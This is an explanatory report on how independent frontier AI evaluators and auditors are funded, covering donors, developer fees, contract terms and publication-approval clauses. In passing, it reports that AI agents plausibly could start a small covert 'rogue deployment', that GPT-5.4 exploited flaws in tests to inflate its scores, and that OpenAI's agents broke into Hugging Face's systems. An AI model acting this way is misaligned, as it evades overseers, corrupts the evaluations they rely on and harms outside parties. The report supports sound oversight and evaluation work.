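# How third-party AI evaluators and auditors are funded and paid

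## Who evaluates frontier AI, what the work costs and where the money comes from

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. They also let some outside organisations run tests, because a developer wants to release its product and its own staff may share its blind spots. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the British and American government institutes, which found safety problems in unreleased models that the developers then fixed.

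Private evaluators get most of their money from philanthropy and from AI developers' fees, while governments fund their own institutes. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announces what may be the largest contract in the field so far, says there is still no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

### Evaluations and audits

Evaluations and audits require different things and therefore differ in cost, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI model, or of the organisation that operates it. Verification is narrower and means checking whether one specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines a company's activities,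 records, technology and claims, then gives assurance that the information is accurate or that the company meets a standard.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction between an audit, which is the formal process, and an evaluation, which is the procedure underlying it. An evaluation might be a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score), red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) or an uplift study (a measure of how much better people do at a task with the model's help).

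A team that gives a model two hundred hacking problems and counts how many it solves has run an evaluation. An auditor checks whether the developer ran the tests it promised and whether the safeguards it described exist, which requires interviews, internal documents and time inside the company.

Nearly all the work outsiders have done so far is evaluation. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. The closest example they found was a review by the non-profit METR of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most third-party evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. That may soon change, since Anthropic and OpenAI promised in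 September 2026 to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's.

### The organisations

METR studies AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks on their own, and asks whether developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research focuses on deception by models. SecureBio assesses biological risks, Irregular works on security, and Transluce specialises in "white-box" evaluation, which examines a model's internal workings as well as its answers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, also run their own tests.

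Brundage and colleagues estimate that the field has a few hundred full-time employees across specialised non-profits and government institutes. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. UK AISI is far larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, while CAISI has substantially fewer resources. These figures are rough, based on public information at the start of 2026, and the field has been growing.

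Developers decide most of what third-party evaluators get to do. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the developer largely controls what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what becomes public. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, provides for outside evaluation of a model's capabilities where OpenAI judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks the framework down for that last condition. Legislators have begun to narrow this discretion. Illinois, for one, will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028.

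### What the work costs

Few evaluators publish their prices, so any cost estimate has to start from the budgets that organisations disclose. One comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff and two years of operations. The goal works out to about $464,000 per staff member per year.

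That number is a full cost that includes rent, travel and administration, not a salary. More importantly, AVERI is a research institute that works on audit policy and standards, and Brundage told Kahn that it had no interest in conducting audits itself. An organization that tests models full-time has expenses that AVERI doesn't, so the figure is probably a better guide to what it costs to employ experts than to what an audit costs.

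Expert staff are still the main expense. The work requires people who understand both machine learning and governance, and Kahn notes that the companies being audited often lure them away with lucrative offers. An evaluator has to match those offers to keep its staff. UK AISI's budget works out to at most £660,000 per member of technical staff, but that money also covers its other employees and everything the institute buys.

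Model use is the next expense. Developers charge for each token, a short chunk of text, that a model takes in or produces. A single question costs very little, but testing an agent that works on a task for hours, with many repeats to average out luck, costs much more. In July 2026 the research institute Epoch AI, which runs widely used benchmarks, received a grant of $600,000 for its compute budget alone, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*, rather more than the cost of one AVERI staff-year. Brundage and colleagues also describe wasted spending from faults in developers' interfaces that show up only after hours of a benchmark run, and from model updates in the middle of a test that invalidate earlier results.

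Writing the tests also costs money. Epoch AI's list includes $200,000 in January 2025 for a pilot of a new benchmark and $70,000 in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems.

Human comparison groups are expensive because the participants must be paid. A score of 60 per cent on a set of programming tasks means little until skilled programmers have tried the same tasks under the same conditions. Uplift studies need one group with the model and one without, and for biology the work may have to happen in a real laboratory. OpenAI's framework lists such laboratory studies among its "resource-intensive" options. None of the public totals above shows how much evaluators spend on human comparison groups or on security.

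Security costs are likely to grow. An evaluator that handles unreleased models or a developer's trade secrets may need vetted staff, hardened computers and perhaps a room on the developer's premises. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body check every evaluator's physical and digital security before the evaluator receives such material. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, expects rising security requirements to make access harder for outsiders who already struggle to get it.

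Much of this spending is fixed. Brundage and colleagues report that an evaluator rarely gets more than a few weeks with a model, and often only days, but it must keep its team together between releases. Fees for individual jobs are therefore a poor way to cover these fixed costs.

Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture announced on 18 September 2026 that each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work inside Anthropic. Together that is at least $400 million a year. If the existing field has 300 people and each costs what AVERI budgets, it costs about $140 million a year. One developer and one contractor could therefore end up outspending everyone else in the field, though the comparison is crude because the $2 billion is an expectation and "capacity" can cover much besides evaluators' time.

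### The forms the money takes

A donation supports an organisation as a whole, and a grant pays for a stated purpose, though the distinction blurs when a foundation gives a grant for "general support". Under a service contract, a client buys specified work. Compute credits provide free or discounted use of models or hardware instead of cash. A government budget pays for public institutes such as UK AISI. For oversight, the important difference between these forms is who makes which decisions.

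| Form | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sets the scope | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | The donor | The evaluator | The donor, by not giving again |
| Grant | The funder, usually from among applicants | The funder sets the topic, the evaluator most of the method | The funder, when the grant ends or the evaluator misses a condition |
| Service contract | The client, often the developer under test | Client and evaluator, by negotiation | The client, on the contract's terms or by not renewing |
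| Compute credits | The company that owns the models or machines | The evaluator, within the provider's limits | The provider, by closing the account |
| Government budget | The government, which usually sets up its own institute | The ministry or the institute | The legislature or the ministry, at the next budget |

Evaluation organisations combine different kinds of funding. METR gets most of its income from donations, several of them from large foundations, and UK AISI is among its supporters. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies but uses a significant quantity of free tokens from them.

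Epoch AI accepts money from AI developers. Its clients since 2024 include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as the British government and an electricity research institute. It aims to charge clients at least what an industry consultant would, to avoid subsidising them. Before it takes on a partner, it asks, among other things, whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

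OpenAI commissioned 300 questions for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI can read the questions and their solutions, apart from 50 that Epoch AI held back. A developer with that access could in principle train its model on the test, and the 50 withheld questions are there to detect this. A general-support grant does not raise this problem, because the donor receives no product. Outsiders know about the arrangement only because Epoch AI described it. Evaluation contracts are almost always confidential, and Brundage and colleagues add that the public and regulators rarely see their terms on scope, access or the right to publish.

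The choice of who builds a test is partly separate from the choice of who runs it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four routes for development: a government can develop evaluations itself, a government can work with contractors, third parties can develop them on grants, or the AI company can develop them directly. One party often runs a test that another paid for. For example, an AI company may run a benchmark that a foundation funded, and the result will then reflect the company's choices about settings and reporting.

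Unless the law comes to require otherwise, an evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, no matter who pays the evaluator's staff. So even a developer that gives an evaluator no money can end the work by withdrawing access.

### Tracing evaluations to their funders

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, is the broadest attempt so far to trace the funding of these evaluations. It covers 75 public system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model to describe its tests and risks. For every evaluation cited in a card, the researchers identified the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders.

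Developers carried out 68 per cent of the 519 mapped evaluations internally, which leaves roughly 166 from outside, or a little over two per card. Different developers use the same outside organisations, and in some cases a developer funds an evaluator that helps assess its models. The count gives a week of expert probing the same weight as a quick benchmark run, so the 68 per cent figure is a poor guide to how much effort goes into each evaluation.

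The study also tested whether funding is more concentrated than chance would produce. There are so few evaluators and funders that some names would recur even if the money were allocated at random. The study found that the actual concentration was significantly higher than that, with a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources appearing repeatedly.

Published donor lists bear this out on a small scale. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund appear on the lists of both METR and Epoch AI, the investor Geoff Ralston on those of METR and AVERI, and the foundation Coefficient Giving on those of AVERI and Epoch AI. Epoch AI's list also shows how far one donor can dominate: Coefficient Giving accounts for about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in donations since 2022 to which the list attaches a sum. (Contract income and smaller gifts are not in that total.)

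Because funding is concentrated, a change of mind at one or two foundations could hurt several evaluators at once. The concentration is not evidence that funders influence evaluators, since it may only reflect how few foundations care about the subject.

The study's main limitation is that it can map only the links that evaluators and funders disclose, and disclosure is poor. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they described their context. The average score for "integrity", which covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid, was 0.15 out of 2, and 17 of the 20 reports scored zero. A low score shows only that a report left this information out. According to Brundage and colleagues, Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside testers without naming them, so nobody can trace their funding. With undisclosed links included, funding could be more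 or less concentrated than the study shows.

### Three positions

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but it thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. There are three main positions on how evaluators should be funded. The first is that evaluators should take no money from the developers they assess and should rely on donors, as METR largely does. The second is that developers should pay, because they create the risk and have the means, under contracts that protect the evaluator's findings. The third is that a pooled fund, an insurer or a government should both choose and pay the evaluator, so that no developer picks its own.

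## The case for taking no money from AI developers

An evaluator that depends on developers' fees can lose income by reporting a problem. Suppose a testing firm earns 40 per cent of its income from one developer. If it publishes a damaging result and the developer hires another firm next time, the testing firm has to replace that income or lay people off. Its managers can foresee this without any threat from the developer. An evaluator that depends on donations may lose the developer's cooperation after a bad report, but it can still pay its staff.

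In principle, donor funding leaves an evaluator free to choose its questions, publish unfavorable findings and withdraw from an evaluation. METR's record is the best evidence on whether this holds in practice.

METR's record suggests that independent funding gives evaluators more freedom to choose their research questions. METR ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools and found that experienced open-source programmers systematically overestimated how much the tools helped them. A company selling such tools would have had little reason to commission the trial. METR's *Why donate?* lists the trial among the work that donors supported, and says independent funding lets the organisation pursue the research it finds most promising.

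In May 2026 METR also published a critical review of the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with AI systems automating AI research (METR, 2026). It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because METR's earlier research had found that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. METR had no fee at stake in the review, but one case can't show that a paid reviewer would have been less critical.

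Refusals are harder to observe, since an evaluator that turns down a job has no report to publish. The argument for being able to refuse is that an evaluator that can afford to do so can hold out for enough time with the model or for the right to publish. METR's early history suggests that doing without a fee is not enough to win those terms. METR took no payment for running evaluations when it first worked on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, but according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that work took place under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, nobody formally expected the findings to affect a release, and METR lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs.

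### METR's rules

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments apart from free tokens. These assessments include both its own tests of models and its reviews of developers' safety reports.

METR names its main donors. Its first large-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. Other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and the German group Effektiv Spenden. The list doesn't give amounts, so outsiders can't work out what share of METR's income comes from any one source. It also doesn't identify the people whose money went into the pooled funds. METR may be keeping some of this confidential deliberately. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes funding among the subjects that staff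 sort into six levels of secrecy, from public to restricted even within the organisation.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in the assessment itself. Readers of a report on one company therefore learn of those conflicts alongside the findings, without having to search a separate page.

For METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information. According to METR's own summary, reposted by Backlist as *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which of their non-public evidence METR might disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*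 (2026) describes this as a notice rather than a request for approval, although METR made small corrections and additions in response to comments.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. Donor-funded evaluators attract the suspicion that they find danger because their donors worry about it. These mixed findings are some evidence against that suspicion, but the evidence is weak because nobody knows what METR's donors hoped to read.

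METR also acknowledges in the *Frontier Risk Report* that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that this influenced the design of the project and some smaller judgment calls. For example, companies could leave the project silently. METR also removed some supporting detail from the public report without marking each removal. A company that pays METR nothing can still affect how METR works, because METR wants access again the next year.

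### Gifts from developers' employees

A ban on company money doesn't settle whether an evaluator should accept donations from the company's employees. Many of them are wealthy, some care a great deal about AI risk, and they understand an evaluator's work better than most donors do. But they also tend to own shares in their employer, so they may have a financial interest in the evaluator's findings.

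METR used to accept donations from individual employees of AI labs, within limits. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that METR was open to these donations subject to constraints such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping the total below half of METR's funding. She gave this as an example of the conflicting incentives from which METR was "definitely not immune". The exchange dates from 2025, since a reply congratulates METR on an October 2024 award it received "last year".

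METR now refuses all donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". METR's page on the donation site Every.org already carried this rule on 25 August 2026, so METR tightened its policy between the 2025 post and that date.

The words "at the direction of" cover gifts made through donor-advised funds, which rich Americans often use. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The charity legally owns the money and pays it out on the donor's recommendation, so the gift formally comes from the charity. Without those words, an employee could give through such a fund and METR could truthfully record the donation as coming from someone else.

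The old ceiling was high enough that AI developers' employees could have given 45 per cent of METR's spending in a year. If METR had spent $10 million that year, a report that angered them could have cost it $4.5 million. The new rule removes that risk, but METR also loses the donations. The rule may still allow donations from former employees, who can keep their shares after they resign, because the published wording mentions only employees.

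AVERI, the audit research institute from the previous section, sets a different limit on whose money it takes. *The Launch of AVERI* lists "several non-executive employees and alums of frontier AI companies" among its donors. Excluding executives keeps out the people who decide which evaluators a company works with, but an engineer with a large shareholding still has a financial interest in the company. The potential conflict of interest is less serious for AVERI than for METR in one respect, because AVERI does not give verdicts on particular models, though it plans pilot audits.

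### AVERI's donors and Epoch AI's ledger

AVERI's donors include Coefficient Giving, Geoff Ralston, the non-profits Halcyon Futures and Fathom, and an insurance start-up called the AI Underwriting Company. No donor provides more than half of its funding. Five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also offered it compute credits.

Having no majority donor is a modest safeguard, because a donor who gives 45 per cent could still close most non-profits by leaving. Brundage doesn't publish the donors' shares. A rule against developers' money also doesn't exclude other donors with a commercial interest, such as the insurer. Brundage wants insurers to take audits into account when they set prices, and a company that sells AI insurance could profit from the standards that AVERI helps to write.

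Epoch AI discloses far more. It publishes the date, purpose and, with one exception, the amount of every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving gave about 96 per cent of the listed total, a degree of reliance on one funder that other organisations might hesitate to reveal. The true share is a little lower, because the list omits small gifts and the size of one grant from Schmidt Sciences, but those missing sums would have to exceed $3.1 million to bring it below 90 per cent.

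Nearly half of Coefficient Giving's total comes from one grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. The next largest donors on the list are the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $646,000 over two grants, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who gave $600,000.

| | METR | AVERI | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | None | None among its listed funders | Yes, for particular projects |
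| Gifts from developers' employees | Refuses them | Accepts them from non-executives and former staff | No rule on its funders page |
| Sums given by each donor | Not on its donor list | Not in its launch announcement | Published for gifts of $70,000 or more, with one exception |
| Largest donor's share | Not public | Less than half | About 96 per cent of listed donations |

Epoch AI's openness about its funding lets readers judge how dependent it is, though it doesn't make Epoch AI less dependent. METR's readers can't make that judgment about METR, even though it has stricter rules about whose money it takes.

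### Restricted grants and short grants

A donor's power also depends on the terms of the gift. If a grant is restricted to a named purpose, the recipient needs the donor's consent to spend it on anything else. The recipient can spend general support on whatever it thinks most useful, including rent and the salaries of staff between projects. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres. If a worrying model appeared in April, Epoch AI would need Coefficient Giving's consent to spend that money on a new test of hacking ability.

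A donor who pays only for named projects has some of a client's power, since the donor chooses the question. The argument for donor funding is therefore strongest for general support. Only $3.41 million of Coefficient Giving's money for Epoch AI, about 7 per cent, has a stated purpose other than general support. Gifts to METR through Every.org also arrive without restrictions, because the site pools them and passes them on in batches.

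An evaluator with a one-year grant has to seek renewal within months of receiving the money, and it may publish its most awkward report just as the funder is deciding. It also can't responsibly promise a researcher a job for longer than the money lasts. A three-year grant lets it hire for three years and makes renewal decisions less frequent. Funders have a sensible reason to prefer short grants, which let them stop paying for poor work sooner. A common compromise is a multi-year commitment paid in yearly instalments, but if the funder can cancel an instalment at will, the evaluator has little more security than it would with a one-year grant.

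Epoch AI's list doesn't include grant lengths. Coefficient Giving made large general-support grants in April 2023, April 2024 and April 2025, then another eighteen months later, in October 2026. These dates would fit a yearly renewal period that was recently extended, but they don't prove it.

### When a donor leaves

Evaluators can lose donors through no fault of their own. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable arm, the FTX Foundation, collapsed too. This removed an estimated $32 million a year in AI safety grants, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter commentary. That figure includes grants for many kinds of research besides evaluation.

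The effect of such a loss depends on the donor's share of the evaluator's income and the size of the evaluator's reserve. An evaluator might spend $10 million a year, hold $5 million in reserve and get 60 per cent of its income from one foundation. If the foundation leaves, the evaluator falls short by $6 million a year and runs out of money in ten months. If its largest donor had given 15 per cent, the same reserve would have lasted more than three years.

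The income of such a group can swing sharply. Revenue at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to the same commentary. The drop probably makes Redwood's finances look worse than they were, because American non-profits often record a multi-year grant in full in the year the donor promises it. They can then report little revenue in later years while the grant is still funding them. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and had $6.5 million in assets left, enough for about two more years at that rate. According to the commentary, the filing doesn't show whether a donor withdrew or a grant ended.

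A donor that survives can also stop giving. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety. It is not an evaluator, but it draws on the same donors. In *Lightcone Infrastructure is looking for funding*, it named Open Philanthropy as its largest funder and Tallinn, who gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as its second largest. In a later appeal, it said that most large funders were unable to fund it.

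Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the philanthropic vehicle of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that this one source provides 30 to 40 per cent of all tracked funding for AI safety research. The estimate may be unreliable, because the commentary describes $336 million both as the foundation's AI safety grants since 2017 and as its grants to all causes since 2011. Epoch AI's list is stronger evidence of dependence, but only for one organisation.

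Coefficient Giving itself published a post titled "AI safety and security need more funders", but it can't fix the concentration of funding alone, because giving less would reduce its share only by leaving the field with less money. METR has looked for money beyond the field's usual donors. Its predecessor organisation received about $1.5 million in 2022 from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, according to the commentary. METR's current list of donors includes the foundation under neither name.

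Having several donors protects an evaluator if one changes its mind, but offers less protection against a collapse in technology shares. Much of the donors' wealth comes from technology companies, so a crash could hit several foundations at once.

### Donors with ties to developers

If evaluators should refuse a developer's money because the developer wants a good result, they should also refuse money from a donor who owns part of the developer. Some donors have such ties, and the people involved in the best-documented case disclosed it themselves.

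Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. He wrote that the foundation would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, particularly given his marriage. When a reader asked about the conflict, he replied that his wife did not plan to sell all her shares, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that he joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025, but finds no evidence that this job directly influenced Coefficient Giving's grants.

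Tallinn is a donor to Epoch AI and a major source of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, and METR lists gifts that the fund recommended. According to the commentary, he also led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in May 2021. If he still holds those shares, he gains when Anthropic's value rises, which would give him a reason to dislike a damaging report on Anthropic and perhaps to welcome one on its competitors.

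An evaluator's own investments can also tie it financially to the AI industry. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these shares would gain value if AI advanced quickly, which is when its research would matter most and when it would need the money. This is a sensible hedge, but it also gives an organisation that measures AI progress a small financial interest in that progress. A rule about who may donate would not cover such investments.

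None of these ties shows that a donor has altered a finding, and no documented case is known. But donors could influence evaluations without changing any report, by choosing which organisations to fund. A foundation that likes a developer's general approach may prefer evaluators who want that developer to succeed, so a harsher evaluator may never get the money to start.

The ties may soon grow. Anthropic's seven co-founders announced in January 2026 that they would give away 80 per cent of their wealth, according to the commentary, which projects a total of up to $37.8 billion. They named no recipients. METR's rule excludes gifts that they make or direct while they work at Anthropic. It is less clear whether it would exclude gifts from a foundation that they endow but independent staff run, or from a pooled fund that mixes their money with other people's. Evaluators that accept no fees from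 developers could still end up getting much of their income indirectly from the value of a developer's shares.

An evaluator can refuse donors who own shares in the companies it tests, or publish donors' names and amounts so readers can judge the conflict of interest themselves. Refusal avoids the conflict but shrinks an already small group of donors. Publication loses fewer donors, but it works only if the amounts are included.

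### Paying enough to hire

METR's account of its difficulties emphasizes staffing more than donors' motives. Barnes wrote in her 2025 post that developers' safety arguments were becoming more complex and depended increasingly on details of how a company had trained its model. METR therefore needed people who might otherwise work at a developer. She wrote that fundraising limited its recruitment "to some degree" because pay at AI companies was rising so fast.

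On its careers page, METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI labs. But equity makes up a large part of what developers pay, and a non-profit has no shares to give. A researcher could earn the same salary at METR and still give up most of the money they might make at a successful developer. Some people will accept that because they care about the work, which may help select independent-minded staff, but METR can't count on an unlimited supply of them.

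Donors have eased the shortage. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR says generous donors and strong interest from candidates allowed it to hire researchers from leading doctoral programmes and an experienced chief operating officer, and to make contractors permanent. Donor funding can evidently support a capable evaluator of METR's size.

It is much less certain that donors can pay for a whole industry. Coefficient Giving's $22.7 million grant to Epoch AI would last about three weeks at the rate Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest in evaluation. Brundage worries about the opposite failure, in which auditors churn out many poor audits to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. A donor-funded evaluator has less reason to do that, but its income doesn't grow when developers release more models. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts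 of Interest* (2025) takes larger, established industries as its model and argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work.

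## The case for letting developers pay under contract rules

A company that builds and profits from a risky product is the obvious party to pay for checking it. Listed companies already pay for their own financial audits. When a foundation pays to test a commercial AI model, it covers part of the cost of bringing that model to market, so charitable money subsidises some very rich companies.

Fees also grow with the amount of work. Suppose an evaluator charges $500,000 to test a model. If developers release twice as many models, its income doubles and it can hire a second team. An evaluator with a fixed grant would have to skip half the models or spend half as long on each. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient for a field that has to grow. It proposes that AI companies fill the gap,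 but through a common fund rather than direct contracts.

Developers have some reason to buy honest work. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the industry body's member developers, lists extra expertise and independent methods among the benefits of outside assessment. A company that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon gains nothing from a test that makes the model look safer than it is. But developers have more reason to want honesty in private reports than in public ones, because a private report lets them fix a problem before customers or regulators hear of it.

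If a contract removes the developer's means of putting pressure on the evaluator, the evaluation doesn't have to rely on the developer's good faith. The contract can fix the fee before work starts, give the evaluator control over the methods and the text of the report, and let the developer remove only trade secrets and security details. A separate rule can limit how much of an evaluator's income comes from any one client. An evaluator that takes no fee doesn't get these protections automatically, as METR's early work on GPT-4 showed.

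### OpenAI's terms for assessors

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) is a rare public statement of how a developer pays its evaluators. OpenAI offers compensation to every third-party assessor, though some decline it on principle. The compensation can be cash, subsidised use of its models, or both. OpenAI states that no payment depends on the results, and argues that the field needs to be well funded to last.

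The terms cover several kinds of work. Some assessors test an unreleased model with their own methods. Others review OpenAI's methods, as they did for gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI had trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could do with it. Few outsiders had the resources to repeat those experiments, so OpenAI asked assessors to criticise them instead. It changed the final procedure in response and gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected. OpenAI also hires specialists to try a model in their own field. For example, biologists used a version that never refuses requests and scored how much it would help a novice.

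A fixed fee removes the most direct incentive to report favourably, because an evaluator paid $300,000 gets the same amount whether it finds the model safe or dangerous. But its findings can still affect whether it gets the next contract. Suppose the evaluator expects three such jobs next year, worth $900,000 in total, and thinks a harsh report would cut its chance of getting them from 90 per cent to 60 per cent. The harsh report then costs it $270,000 in expected income, almost as much as the original fee. The evaluator's income over the two years still depends on what it finds, even though each contract obeys the rule against contingent fees.

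The size and design of an evaluation can also affect its result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI test of hacking ability in which a model did up to 59 per cent better when the testers raised its budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and was still improving at the higher figure. A developer that commissions only the smaller test will get a more reassuring number without influencing anyone's judgment.

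Evaluators also make judgment calls that can change the headline figure. The same playbook describes METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which estimated the length of task the model could complete, measured by the time a human would need. The first estimate was about 13 hours. METR's reviewers then found that the model had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding those successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. METR took no fee, so nobody could suspect it of lowering the estimate to please a client. A paid evaluator that made the same correct decision would have to explain its reasoning in enough detail for readers to check it.

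OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to report such decisions, along with the model's budget and tools. It also says that OpenAI asks those who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This makes technical sense because a model tested with poor tools will look weaker than it is. But the company being tested is still making a request about how the test is run, so an evaluator needs a contract that leaves it free to refuse.

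### Approval before publication

OpenAI's 2025 post includes excerpts from its agreements with assessors. One allows an assessor to use its work for research and academic publication only if it first submits the text to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, but the excerpt doesn't limit OpenAI to those grounds or set a deadline for a reply. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual agreements may be tighter.

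This power matters even when the fee is fixed, because it affects which findings the public sees. If ten evaluators each write a report, three of them critical, and the developer refuses to approve two of the critical ones, the public sees eight reports, only one of them critical. Readers will think that one report in eight found a problem, when the true figure was three in ten, even though no evaluator softened a finding or earned more for a favorable one.

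There is no documented case of OpenAI refusing approval because a finding was unfavourable, but the confidentiality terms would make such a case hard to discover. The excerpts define both the assessor's work and the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an evaluator who was refused permission might be unable to publish either the finding or the clause that blocked it. Under another excerpt, most information other than trade secrets stops being confidential after two years, but OpenAI will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

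The clause probably restricts evaluators most where testing is most useful. OpenAI's definition of confidential information covers the outputs of any model version that the public can't use at the time of publication. Under one excerpt, researchers can publish non-commercial work based on a generally available version without approval, so an outsider can repeat many tests after release. But OpenAI also gives evaluators access to versions without safety training, which show what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards. OpenAI never releases those versions of its flagship models, so an evaluator still needs its permission to publish what may be the most worrying results.

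In practice, OpenAI has approved several reports. It lists METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5 among those published after its review. METR took no fee but was still subject to the clause, so an evaluator can't escape it by refusing money. However, an evaluator that depends on OpenAI for income has more to lose if it disputes OpenAI's refusal to approve a report.

Later arrangements give evaluators somewhat firmer rights. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days inside OpenAI investigating how its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the evaluators' report except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. This guaranteed that the public would at least learn that the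 investigation had happened and under what terms. The published report also explained how much the redactions mattered.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed narrower limits for the evaluators he wants to bring into his company. A developer could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The weak point is "commercially sensitive", because a finding that a safeguard fails half the time is commercially sensitive to the company that sells it. The contract would have to define the term or let someone other than the developer apply it.

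### SecureBio's rules and the FrontierMath case

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, shows that a paid evaluator can set conditions on its funding. It asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment, accepts no money for other assessments, and states in every public report whether it received funding. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. Its rules don't specify how it decides which firms to charge.

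An evaluator helps readers by stating when it received no fee. If it mentions only the payments it receives, a reader who finds no mention of money can't tell whether the work was free or the evaluator forgot to say. Because SecureBio charges only for costs, it also loses no profit when a client leaves. But it may still have to pay the staff who did the work, so losing a regular client could hurt.

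Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can point out confidential business information. They may not remove results to hide poor performance. If SecureBio withholds something, it tells readers whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. It also says publicly when it thinks it had too little access to judge a model properly.

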